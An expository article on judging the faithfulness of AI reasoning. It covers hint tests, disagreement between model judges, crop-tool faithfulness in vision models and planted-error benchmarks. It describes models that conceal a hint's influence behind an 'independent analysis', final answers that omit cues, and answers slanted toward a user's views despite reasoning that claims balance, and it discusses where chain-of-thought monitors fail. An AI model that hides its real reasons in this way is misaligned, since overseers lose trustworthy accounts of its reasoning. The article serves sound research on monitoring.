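# Model judges as a measure of faithful reasoning and image-tool use in AI systems

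## What does it mean for reasoning or a tool call to be faithful, and what is a model judge?

Since about 2022, developers have routinely had language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Many current models also call tools as they write. The model writes a request, a separate program carries it out, and the result is added to the text from which the model continues. Researchers on faithfulness study whether the chain of thought and tool calls accurately show how the model reached its answer, and much of their work relies on verdicts from a second model, called the judge.

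### Thinking with images

The most important tool here crops a picture and enlarges the crop. A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text, and its image encoder often shrinks each picture first. Wu and Xie (2023), in *V**, gave typical encoder sizes of 224 by 224 or 336 by 336 pixels, at which a distant street sign in a large photograph disappears. Newer encoders accept far more pixels, but small objects and dense text still cause errors. A model that can crop and enlarge the region around the sign recovers the detail. OpenAI called this "thinking with images" in 2025, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, credit its o3 model with making the practice popular.

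One complete attempt at a question is a run. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, build a run from free text in which the model reasons, tool calls, and a final answer that ends it. Only a tool call produces an output, which may be a new image, a number or an error message. With symbols borrowed from Zhao and colleagues, a run with two crops goes

$$z_1 \rightarrow v_1 \rightarrow z_2 \rightarrow v_2 \rightarrow z_3 \rightarrow \hat{y}$$

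where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are stretches of reasoning that each end in a request for a region, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the crops that come back, $z_3$ is the last stretch of reasoning, and $\hat{y}$ is the answer. A run without crops shrinks to $z_1 \rightarrow \hat{y}$, and the model answers from the whole picture. Whatever the model writes after a crop can draw on that crop. It can also draw on the whole picture, which remains available throughout, and most of the difficulty in judging such runs comes from that.

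Two sets of test questions recur in this work. V*, from Wu and Xie, has 191 multiple-choice questions about photographs averaging 2246 by 1582 pixels. Of these, 115 are about an attribute of a small object, such as its colour, and 76 are about the relative position of two objects. HR-Bench, introduced by Wang, Ding and colleagues in *Divide, Conquer and Combine* (2024), has similar questions about 200 images at 8K resolution and repeats them with 4K versions cropped around the relevant objects. Humans score 99 percent on V*. GPT-4V, the best commercial system Wu and Xie tried in 2023, scored 55 percent, and in November 2026 Zhao and colleagues listed open models of only four billion parameters at about 93 percent. Random guessing scores 36 percent because the position questions have only two options.

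### Correct, plausible, faithful

A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about how the model got it. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested DeepEyes, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to crop images, on V* with and without its tool. It scored 83.3 percent both times. Some crops may have helped and others hurt, but the accuracy figure doesn't show that any crop contributed.

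Plausibility and faithfulness are properties of a model's explanation, whereas correctness is a property of its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that most later authors cite. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In the paper's example, a court receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the court will act on reasons that played no part in the forecast, which may be worse than having no explanation.

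An explanation can help people without being faithful, so measuring its helpfulness does not establish its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations coincide with the right answers, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided anything. Human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg exclude them from the evaluation of faithfulness altogether because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanation would not need the explanation.

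The same argument applies to a model judge that reads a chain of thought and rates it, because the judge has the same text a human rater would have and no more access to the computation behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation approximates the process and so loses information. They ask for a graded notion under which a method can be faithful enough for a given use. Most later researchers have instead picked a narrower property that they can test and still call it faithfulness, though the property varies considerably between them.

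### What studies of text test

The best-known experiment on text reasoning is the hint test. A researcher adds a remark such as "a professor thinks the answer is C" to a question and keeps the runs in which the model switches to C. The switch itself shows that the hint influenced the answer, so the judge only has to check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

Even that is ambiguous, because a model may mention the professor's opinion in passing and then present its answer as the result of independent calculation. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, distinguishes between mentioning the hint and depending on it, which means treating it in the text as a reason for the answer. Judges that apply these two standards report different rates for the same runs. In a stronger sense, an answer depends on the reasoning if different reasoning would have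 led to a different answer. Readers can't determine this from the text alone. It requires an intervention test, in which the researcher alters the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes.

Two further properties concern the chain as an argument: whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and whether any essential steps are missing. *C2-Faith* (2026) is a benchmark that separates the two, since every written step can be valid while the decisive one is absent. It takes worked solutions from an existing dataset and inserts errors or deletes steps at recorded places, so that judges can be scored against known flaws. These properties are easier to check than dependence, but they are closer to plausibility, since a model could guess the answer and then write a complete and valid derivation of it.

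### Four runs with the same right answer

Suppose a model that can use image tools is given a large photograph of a crowded harbour and asked which of four colours the flag on the smallest boat is. The flag is green, and the model answers "green" in each of four runs.

In run A, the model crops the boat, writes that the flag is green, and answers. In run B, it makes the same crop, which clearly shows the flag, but writes that no flag is there. In run C, it crops an empty stretch of quay and writes that the crop shows the green flag. In run D, it crops the same empty quay, writes that the flag is absent, and answers from the whole photograph.

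| Run | Crop | Is the crop relevant? | Is it sufficient? | Did the model read it correctly? | Did the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the flag | yes | yes | yes | unknown |
| B | the flag | yes | yes | no | unknown |
| C | empty quay | no | no | no | unknown |
| D | empty quay | no | no | yes | unknown |

Hou and colleagues call a crop relevant if it contains at least one object the question is about. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines relevance slightly differently, as whether the crops support the answer the model gave. The two definitions agree on the harbour runs, but if a model cropped the green flag and answered "red", the crop would be relevant only by Hou and colleagues' definition.

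Sufficiency is more demanding. Liu and colleagues give a judge only the crops, have it answer the question afresh, and compare its answer with the reference. Suppose the question were whether the flag is left or right of a lighthouse. A crop of the flag alone would be relevant and still not sufficient. (With four options, a judge that sees only the quay will also guess "green" now and then, so a pass on this check carries some luck.)

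Zhao and colleagues use faithfulness to mean correct reading, which requires the model's text to agree with what the returned crop contains. They say explicitly that a model can zoom into the wrong region and still behave faithfully. Run D, which correctly reports an empty quay, is therefore faithful by their definition but unfaithful by that of Hou and colleagues, and run B is the reverse. Both definitions are valid, but they measure different things, so a faithfulness percentage means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

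Real models have behaved much like runs B and C. Zhao and colleagues show a question that three models all correctly answered "Mickey Mouse". CodeV, the model that Hou and colleagues trained, cropped the right area but wrote that the target was not in it, then made further zooms. DeepEyes and another cropping model, Pixel-Reasoner, wrote that they saw the target after the researchers had replaced the crop with a random or black image.

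Even run A is marked "unknown" in the last column of the table, because enough green may have survived in the shrunken photograph for the model to answer without the crop. Wang and colleagues distinguish cases where the content of the returned image shapes the answer from a shortcut where the act of calling the tool shapes it, for instance by raising the model's confidence in a guess it already had. The written run looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to replace the crop and see whether the answer changes.

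Another test is whether the crop was needed. The annotation instructions in *$R^2$* (2026) count a crop as necessary only if it reveals a relevant detail that was hard to see before, with the caution that a correct answer does not prove the crop helped. By that standard, a crop can be redundant even if it is relevant and the model read it correctly.

### What a judge receives and returns

A model judge is a language or vision-language model that evaluates another model's output, usually against written criteria. Hou and colleagues use a very simple judge. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives a fixed instruction, the question and one crop. It returns 1 if the crop clearly shows any object mentioned in the question and 0 otherwise. The researchers count a run as faithful if at least one of its crops scores 1, and they report the share of correctly answered runs that are faithful. For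 the four harbour runs, that share is 50 percent.

This judge never receives the whole photograph, the model's reasoning or its answer. Its input is the same for runs A and B, and the same for C and D, so no improvement to the judge could make it distinguish the runs in either pair. Hou and colleagues deliberately left the reasoning out of the version of the check they used for training, because they found in early experiments that judging the model's code and thoughts directly was brittle and expensive.

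Other designs give the judge more information. The judge in *FaithEyes* (2026) sees the original image next to the processed one and answers "true" or "false". It is told to accept a blurry crop if the crop contains the target. *$R^2$* also gives the annotator the earlier history and the model's immediate response, but not the model's later actions or the reference answer. The annotator then chooses among four labels, from "necessary" to "unclear". For text, the judge in Young's study reads a chain of thought and answers yes or no.

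Judges of this kind are static, meaning that their weights and prompt stay fixed while the judged model is trained or replaced. Researchers can therefore use the same standard to compare two models, or one model early and late in training, but the judge's blind spots also stay the same. A static judge can still give different verdicts on the same item, so Liu and colleagues run theirs several times on each item and combine the verdicts.

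Researchers use models instead of human raters mainly because there are too many outputs to rate by hand. In one training procedure, Zhao and colleagues generate 12 runs for each of 384 questions at every step, for 40 steps. That is over 184,000 runs, and each batch must be scored before training can continue. The judge in this procedure only compares answers with references, and checking every crop as well would multiply the work. A program could check crops against human-drawn boxes around the targets, but people would have to annotate every image.

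People usually justify trusting such verdicts by citing *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But those preferences were between chatbot replies, and *C2-Faith* (2026) still described it as unclear whether judges can reliably tell reasoning that supports an answer from reasoning that merely sounds right.

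*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that human ratings remain an important reference for validating judges. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies more to judges of dependence than to judges of relevance. Agreement with people is good evidence for a judge of relevance, because anyone can see whether a flag is in a crop. But a judge of dependence that agreed perfectly with human raters might only share their impression, since people can't see whether the answer depended on the crop.

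### Rewards and error rates

Some developers use verdicts for training as well as measurement. In reinforcement learning, the model under training, called the policy model, makes several attempts at a question. Each attempt receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with higher rewards become more likely. A common variant compares the attempts at one question with each other. In the form that Zhao and colleagues use, run $i$ in a group gets the advantage

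$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If only the final answer earns reward, runs A to D each receive 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is zero. Training then has no reason to prefer the model that read the flag to the one that saw it on an empty quay.

A judge can miss faulty items or wrongly flag sound ones. Its detection rate is the share of faulty items it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags. Suppose 20 of 100 runs are faulty, and a judge flags 15 of those and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Its detection rate is 75 percent and its false alarm rate is 10 percent, yet about a third of its 23 flags are wrong because sound runs outnumber faulty ones four to one. The false positive and false negative rates that Zhao and colleagues report measure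 how often the judged model misreads its crops, not how often the judge errs, and they take the judge's verdicts as given.

Plain agreement can mislead when one verdict dominates. A judge that never flags anything agrees with the truth on 80 of these 100 runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters gave their verdicts independently, each at its own usual rate. For the judge that never flags, both are 0.80 and kappa is 0. For the judge that flags 23 runs, observed agreement is 0.87, expected agreement is 0.66, and kappa is about 0.62.

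## Why do different judges report different faithfulness rates for the same reasoning?

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, acknowledged the hint in only 39 percent of the cases where a hint had changed its answer. In March 2026, Young reported rates for DeepSeek-R1 of 74.8 percent with one judge and 94.8 percent with another. Different hints and a newer version of the model may explain part of the difference between the 2025 figure and Young's, but they cannot explain the difference between Young's two figures, because both judges classified the same 1,193 chains of thought.

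### How the hint test works

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 by adding misleading cues to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. They found that the cues swayed models whose chains of thought never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models, planting six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU and GPQA, two multiple-choice exams. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. Each model first answered a question without a hint. Young then picked one of the three wrong options at random, added a hint that pointed to it, and ran the model again. A run counted only if the second answer differed from the first and matched the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these runs in which a judge finds that the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

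The hint points to a wrong option because better reasoning would seldom lead the model there. *CRoS* (2026), a study of training for more faithful reasoning, uses a stricter hint test. It includes only questions that the model first answered correctly, and it makes them open-ended so that a lucky guess rarely matches the hint.

Five of Young's hints add a sentence or a tag to the question. The comparison of judges excludes the sixth, which only reorders the options and so adds no text for a judge to look for. Running 12 models on 498 questions with each of the five hints gives 29,880 hinted runs. In 10,276 of them, about a third, the model changed its answer to the hinted option.

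### Three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases

Young classified all of these cases in three ways. The cheapest is a detector with 38 word patterns, such as "professor" followed by "believes", or "grading key". It counts any match as faithful. The second is a pipeline that runs the same detector, then sends the chains without a match to a panel of three models (GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash), which decides by majority vote. The pipeline therefore passes every chain the detector passes, and may pass more. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, which judged every case on its own for about $49 in total.

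The detector found 74.4 percent of the cases faithful, the pipeline 82.6 percent and Sonnet 69.7 percent. The differences are far larger for some hints than for others:

| Hint | Cases | Detector | Pipeline | Sonnet | Pipeline minus Sonnet | Kappa, pipeline and Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: a professor believes it | 2,034 | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% | +43.4 | 0.06 |
| Consistency: you chose it before | 650 | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% | +33.1 | 0.11 |
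| Metadata: a tag gives it as the key | 1,531 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 | 0.36 |
| Unethical: a stolen key gives it | 3,232 | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% | +9.0 | 0.35 |
| Grader: the grading system expects it | 2,829 | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% | +2.9 | 0.42 |

(The detector's figures do not quite fit together. Young's rates by model average 74.4 percent, but the rates by hint type in the table average about 82 percent. The pipeline and Sonnet figures are consistent.)

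Two judges can report similar rates and still disagree on many individual cases. For grader hints, the pipeline's and Sonnet's rates differ by only 2.9 points, but the two gave opposite verdicts on 543 of the 2,829 cases. The pipeline alone passed 313 and Sonnet alone passed 230, so most of the disagreements cancel out in the overall rates.

The pipeline and Sonnet also rank the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline, at 98.9 percent, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3 percent, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67, but with only 12 models its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. Qwen's fall comes largely from the sycophancy hint, which plants a professor's opinion. Sonnet passed only 24.2 percent of Qwen's sycophancy cases, compared with 96.4 percent of its grader cases, which plant a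 grading key. With Sonnet as judge, a study that used only the sycophancy hint would therefore report a much lower faithfulness rate for Qwen than one that used only the grader hint.

### What a kappa of 0.06 means here

Of the sycophancy cases, the pipeline and Sonnet both passed 1,095, the pipeline alone passed 883, Sonnet alone passed 2, and neither passed 54. They agree on 1,149 of 2,034 cases, so

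$$p_o = \frac{1095 + 54}{2034} = 0.565$$

The pipeline passed 97.2 percent of the cases in this table and Sonnet 53.9 percent. If each had handed out its verdicts at those rates without looking at the text, they would still have agreed on

$$p_e = 0.972 \times 0.539 + 0.028 \times 0.461 = 0.537$$

of them. Cohen's kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06$$

The judges' low kappa reflects the gap between their pass totals, not random answering. The pipeline passes 1,978 cases and Sonnet passes 1,097, so they must disagree on at least 881, and kappa cannot exceed about 0.064. They agree almost as much as these totals allow, since the pipeline also passes nearly every case that Sonnet passes. One would expect this pattern if the two classifiers look at much the same thing and Sonnet applies a stricter standard.

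Kappa is also known to be unreliable when one verdict dominates, as it does in the pipeline's column. Some researchers therefore report a different chance correction, Gwet's AC1, which takes the expected agreement to be $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average of the two pass rates. On the sycophancy table, AC1 is about 0.31, which is higher than kappa but still poor.

### Mention and dependence

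Young traces the disagreement to chains that mention a suggested answer but don't present it as the reason for the model's own answer. In one example, a model writes that the professor suggested B, then continues, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The detector passes this chain because it checks whether the text mentions the professor's suggestion. Sonnet checks whether the text presents the answer as depending on that suggestion, and fails the chain because the text treats the professor's opinion as incidental and the analysis as the reason.

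The hint-type figures suggest this accounts for nearly the whole sycophancy gap. The detector matched about 1,969 of the 2,034 chains, and the panel added only about nine more. So of the 883 chains that the pipeline passed and Sonnet failed, the pipeline had passed about 870 or more on a word match alone, without any model reading them.

Sonnet judged 46 percent of the sycophancy cases unfaithful, but that figure is not the rate at which the models concealed the professor. The pipeline found an acknowledgment in all but 56 chains, under 3 percent. Sonnet mostly objected to chains that mention the professor and then reason without using the hint. Young's judge prompt assigns "NO" both to these chains and to chains that never mention the hint.

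Young calls both readings defensible, but the dependence standard is better on one point. In each selected case, the model had given a different answer before the hint appeared, then switched to the option the hint named. If the professor did move the model to B, "I also arrive at B" is a false account of the answer, and the mention standard passes a text that would mislead anyone who believed it.

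As Young describes it, Sonnet fails the chain because the model appears to have reached B through its own analysis. That is an odd reason, because if the model really had reached B that way, the chain would be accurate and should pass. The verdict is right only if the hint influenced the answer, which the judge cannot learn from the chain. The prompt does state that the model changed its answer to match the hint, but the judge must then decide whether the hint "actually influenced the reasoning". The useful question is whether the chain mentions that influence.

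The mention standard is also useful for monitoring, even when the rest of the chain is a rationalisation. If the chain includes "the professor suggested B", someone monitoring the model learns that a cue was present and can run the question again without it.

Nor does a moved answer prove influence in every single case. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, work out what a comparison of hinted and unhinted runs can establish. Suppose a model gives answer B with probability $p_0$ without the hint and $p_1$ with it. Then the share of the hinted B answers that the hint must have influenced is at least

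$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

If a model answers B in 10 percent of runs without the hint and in 40 percent with it, $R$ is 0.75. The hint influenced at least three quarters of the B answers given with it, but the experiment cannot show which ones. Bürger and colleagues therefore judge the chains as a set and count a failure when the share that acknowledges the hint is below $R$.

Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, which is too few runs to estimate $p_0$ and $p_1$ for each question. An unknown number of the 10,276 answers may therefore have changed for reasons other than the hint, and a statement like "I also arrive at B" could occasionally be true. I don't expect such statements to be true in most of the 883 disputed chains, but the selection supports the dependence standard only on average, not in each case.

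### Disagreement that the definition does not explain

The difference between checking whether the reasoning mentions a hint and checking whether it depends on one cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the panel in Young's pipeline received the same prompt as Sonnet. The pipeline judged 1,791 cases unfaithful, all of which had gone to the panel with that prompt, and Sonnet judged 722 of them (40 percent) faithful. For metadata hints, Sonnet judged 297 of 607 faithful. In Young's example, a chain settles on D as most consistent with "the expected format", which Sonnet took as an implicit reference to the metadata tag.

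Part of the difference may come from how much of each chain the judges received. Young reports in the companion study that the panel received 4,000 characters of each chain and Sonnet received 8,000, taken from the beginning and the end. The median chain ran from 827 to 3,818 tokens depending on the model, so at roughly four characters a token, many chains would exceed the panel's limit. If a chain's only acknowledgment was in the omitted middle, the judge would count it as having none. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the judges themselves.

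In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison, using two judges from different companies with the same rubric. They gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as emails that reveal political views, and checked whether the chain of thought states a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. In one case, the user wants arguments for a town hall on resettling refugees. The model writes in its reasoning that it will give balanced talking points, but its answer argues only for the side that the planted material favours.

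Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna agreed on these chains with an AC1 of 0.751, well above the 0.31 for Young's sycophancy cases. A shared rubric evidently helps, though the cues and chains also differed. Even so, GPT-5.6-Luna gave all 15 models a higher rate than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and the two judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.846. Gema and colleagues' main findings held under both judges, including that models state the decision less often when the cue comes through a tool than when the user supplies it. Comparisons within one model seem to change less from judge to judge than the rates themselves do.

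Changing only the wording of a judge's prompt can also change the reported rate substantially. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into a model's correct reasoning and made it continue from there. When the model still reached the right answer, a judge decided whether it had silently ignored the error or openly corrected it. The share labelled "silent" ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent across four wordings of the judge prompt, all applied to the same 15,336 continuations.

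Here human labels helped to choose between the wordings. Two annotators labelled 500 continuations and agreed at a kappa of 0.93. On the rows that the four wordings covered, the best wording matched the human consensus 84 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the prompt that Jia and Mu had used for their main results. Young's study has no human labels, so it shows that the three classifiers differ but not which is most often right, even by its own standard.

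People and model judges agree well on whether a response mentions a cue. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), a person who had not seen the judge's verdicts labeled 100 responses as silent about a planted cue or not, and agreed with the judge on 97 (kappa 0.94). This is good evidence that a model can judge mention, but not that it can judge dependence, which requires interpreting what a sentence does in an argument.

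The reported rate also depends on which text the judge reads. Many reasoning models produce a long private chain of reasoning and then a short answer for the user. With a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5 percent of the chains and 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 percent and zero, so a judge that read only the answers would find that this model never acknowledged its hints.

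Young suggests three reasons why Sonnet's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is so much higher than the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues reported: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The professor in Young's hint, for instance, adds that the question has a well-established answer, and the stolen-key hint tells the model outright to use the key. Since all three factors differ at once, the two figures are not evidence that DeepSeek-R1 became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

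### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

Both of Young's standards require the hint to appear in the text in some form. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Every explanation leaves things out, as Jacovi and Goldberg had noted. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain that omits the professor may still be faithful in what it does say if it correctly reports the considerations that led to B.

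Zaman and Srivastava tested this on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The hint test labelled at least 80 percent of the chains unfaithful in every setting. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots. The answer changed, which meant the chain had mattered, in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings and in up to 60 percent in one. A second test, which makes the model unlearn single reasoning steps, found at least one step that mattered in half or more of the eligible chains from Llama-3.2-3B.

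These results show that a chain can affect the answer without naming the hint, but not that the chain is an honest account of where the answer came from. Suppose the professor's remark leads a model to write a slanted argument for B, and that argument leads it to answer B. Deleting the argument would change the answer, so the chain passes the three-dots test, but a reader still couldn't tell that the professor's remark influenced the answer.

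Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and measured the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 at 16 samples. They take this as a sign that single chains are often merely incomplete. But the measure is generous, because a model that mentions the hint in one chain out of ten would score $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 0.81, even though someone who reads a single chain would miss the hint nine times out of ten. Extra samples made little difference for metadata tags or for black squares that marked an answer, so those omissions look systematic and compression is a poor explanation for them.

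Bürger and colleagues accept that a chain need only include the key factors, but find that models omit those too. On a hard diagnosis task, they looked at correct answers that the model almost never reached without a chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of these answers, but this influence almost never appeared in the chains. Such an omission may be compatible with faithfulness in Zaman and Srivastava's sense, but a reader checking the chain for bias would miss it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is not sufficient for interpretability without further verification. This is consistent with Zaman and Srivastava's position, since they do not claim that all chains are faithful and they too recommend causal tests alongside the hint test.

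Given this objection, "does not mention the hint" should be treated only as a finding about the text, and a judge prompt should not ask about several properties in one question. The hint judge in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) must decide whether the reasoning will "REFERENCE or RELY ON" a planted answer or reach its answer independently. A chain that cites the planted answer and then claims an independent analysis fits both descriptions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, counts only explicit references to the hint and calls the result an acknowledgment rate, which is a narrower measure and much easier to interpret.

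Gema and colleagues have their judge give separate verdicts on whether the chain mentions the preference, whether it cites the source, and whether it states a decision to act on the preference. In the professor example, a judge using this rubric would find that the chain mentions the preference and cites the source but does not state a decision to act on it. The pipeline and Sonnet could agree on all three verdicts and still disagree about whether to call the chain faithful.

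## Can judges find a wrong or missing step in a chain of thought?

Young's comparison had no known correct verdicts to score the classifiers against, and the same problem arises with judges that look for mistakes in reasoning. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of open-weight models check 1,536 solutions that reached the right answer to a competition problem, and the panel reported a defect in 505 of them. The verdicts alone don't show whether each report was a false alarm or identified a real flaw in reasoning that still reached the right answer.

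Researchers can avoid this by planting errors in sound reasoning, because they then know where each error is and can use the original for comparison. A judge that recognises the error will flag only the damaged copy, while one that flags reasoning too readily will flag both.

### How Mittal and Arike planted errors

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, March 2026) uses 450 solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled 800,000 steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. The labellers had marked every step of these 450 solutions as correct and useful. The median solution has 13 steps.

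To test wrong steps, Mittal and Arike had a language model rewrite one step per solution, chosen at random from between 30 and 90 percent of the way through. The model was told to break the logic but keep the style, for instance by flipping an inequality or applying the wrong rule. "Add 19x" might become "subtract 19x". In another example, "5! = 120" becomes "4! = 24", which is true but no longer follows from the earlier steps. To test missing steps, they deleted 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of the steps in the same range.

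The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, all released in 2025. In the single-step task, the judge receives the solution up to the rewritten step and marks whether that step follows. In the whole-chain task, it receives the full solution and identifies the first step that doesn't follow, or reports that all steps do. Both tasks were then repeated with the undamaged solutions to measure false alarms.

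| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: errors detected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: false alarms | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Single step: difference | 71.3 | 65.1 | 81.6 |
| Whole chain: errors detected | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole chain: exact step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole chain: false alarms | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Whole chain: detected minus false alarms | 34.4 | 39.1 | 53.8 |

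### Why false alarms change the ranking

On single steps, DeepSeek detects the most errors and GPT-4.1 the fewest. But DeepSeek also flags almost three in ten sound steps. Subtracting each judge's false-alarm rate from its detection rate puts DeepSeek last and o4-mini first by ten points. This subtraction keeps a judge from scoring well just by flagging many steps. A judge that flags every step detects every error but scores zero, as does one that flags 30 percent of steps at random, because both flag sound steps as often as faulty ones.

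Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, writes the same quantity for pairs of damaged and undamaged runs:

$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $b_{10}$ is the number in which the judge flags only the damaged run, and $b_{01}$ is the number in which it flags only the sound run. Pairs in which it flags both or neither add to neither count.

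Ghafouri planted faults in the runs of AI agents that work with medical records, and varied what six open-weight judges could see. Judges that saw only the task and the final answer flagged 56 percent of the correct runs, and their $\Delta$ was −0.01 for faults that left the answer unchanged. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record system's replies, $\Delta$ for these faults rose to 0.81, with 7 percent false alarms. Adding the agent's written reasoning did not help further, and for faults that changed the answer it lowered $\Delta$ from 0.68 to 0.59, possibly because some judges believed the agent's explanation and did not flag a real fault.

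Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate gives the two equal weight, which makes judges look better than they are when errors are rare. If one step in 20 were wrong, about 14 percent of DeepSeek's flags would be right, compared with 28 percent of GPT-4.1's and 32 percent of o4-mini's. Mittal and Arike suggest that several judges together could detect more than 98 percent of the errors. But if a flag from any one of the three counted as a detection, the false alarm rate would be at least DeepSeek's 29.6 percent.

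### Noticing an error and locating it

On whole chains, the judges flag 88 to 94 percent of the damaged solutions but name the exact step in only 56 to 68 percent. Mittal and Arike conclude that locating an error is much harder than noticing one. But the judges also flag 40 to 55 percent of the perfect solutions, which suggests another explanation. Each judge has to name the first step that doesn't follow, so a judge that wrongly flags an early step can't name the planted error further on.

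By a rough calculation, ordinary false alarms could account for most of the cases in which a judge named the wrong step. The planted step lies on average about 56 percent of the way through a solution. If a judge's false alarms fall evenly along a solution, and it raises the same ones on the damaged copy, they would come before the planted step in about 31 percent of solutions for GPT-4.1, 27 percent for DeepSeek and 23 percent for o4-mini. The judges actually named a wrong step in 32, 33 and 26 percent. False alarms would also explain why all three judges tend to point too early. Some of the remaining wrong answers are near misses. When a judge flagged a damaged solution, the step it named was within two steps of the planted one 76 to 81 percent of the time.

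The false alarm figures may be too high. The prompts that Mittal and Arike print for these two tasks have a place for the steps but not for the problem. A judge given only the steps could flag a sound step as unsupported because it uses a number from the problem.

Locating an error is hard even when the judge needn't decide whether there is one. In *CatchBench* (2026), 11 models had to name the decisive mistake in agent runs that were known to have failed. Eight of them, the strongest group, were right 33 to 45 percent of the time, although the runs averaged fewer than nine steps. (Long steps were cut to 1,500 characters, so some of the evidence may have been missing.)

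Finding an error is much easier when the judge can compare the text with a source. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers based on retrieved documents, some of which had been altered. When the judges flagged an error, they cited an altered passage 94.0 to 98.5 percent of the time. A step in a chain of thought usually has no such source, so the judge has to work out what should have followed.

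A judge can also find the right place and still misjudge it. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. On one dataset, in 38 percent of the cases where a model called both notes faulty, it cited the relevant sentence in both, though that sentence was wrong in only one. Citing the right sentence is therefore good evidence that a judge recognised an error only if the judge also accepts the correct version.

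### Missing steps

For incomplete solutions, the judge sees the problem and the remaining steps and rates from 0 to 4 how much of the necessary reasoning is present. A 4 means all of it is present, and a 2 means several important steps are missing. When 70 percent of the middle was removed, which takes six steps out of a 13-step solution, the average ratings were still 2.95 from GPT-4.1, 3.29 from DeepSeek and 2.91 from o4-mini.

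GPT-4.1 also supplied the reference scores, for which it was given the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. Its average score fell from 3.47 with 10 percent of the steps removed to 2.17 with 70 percent removed. All three judges gave higher scores than the reference at every level of removal, and they were poor at telling which solutions were more complete. At 70 percent removal, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek.

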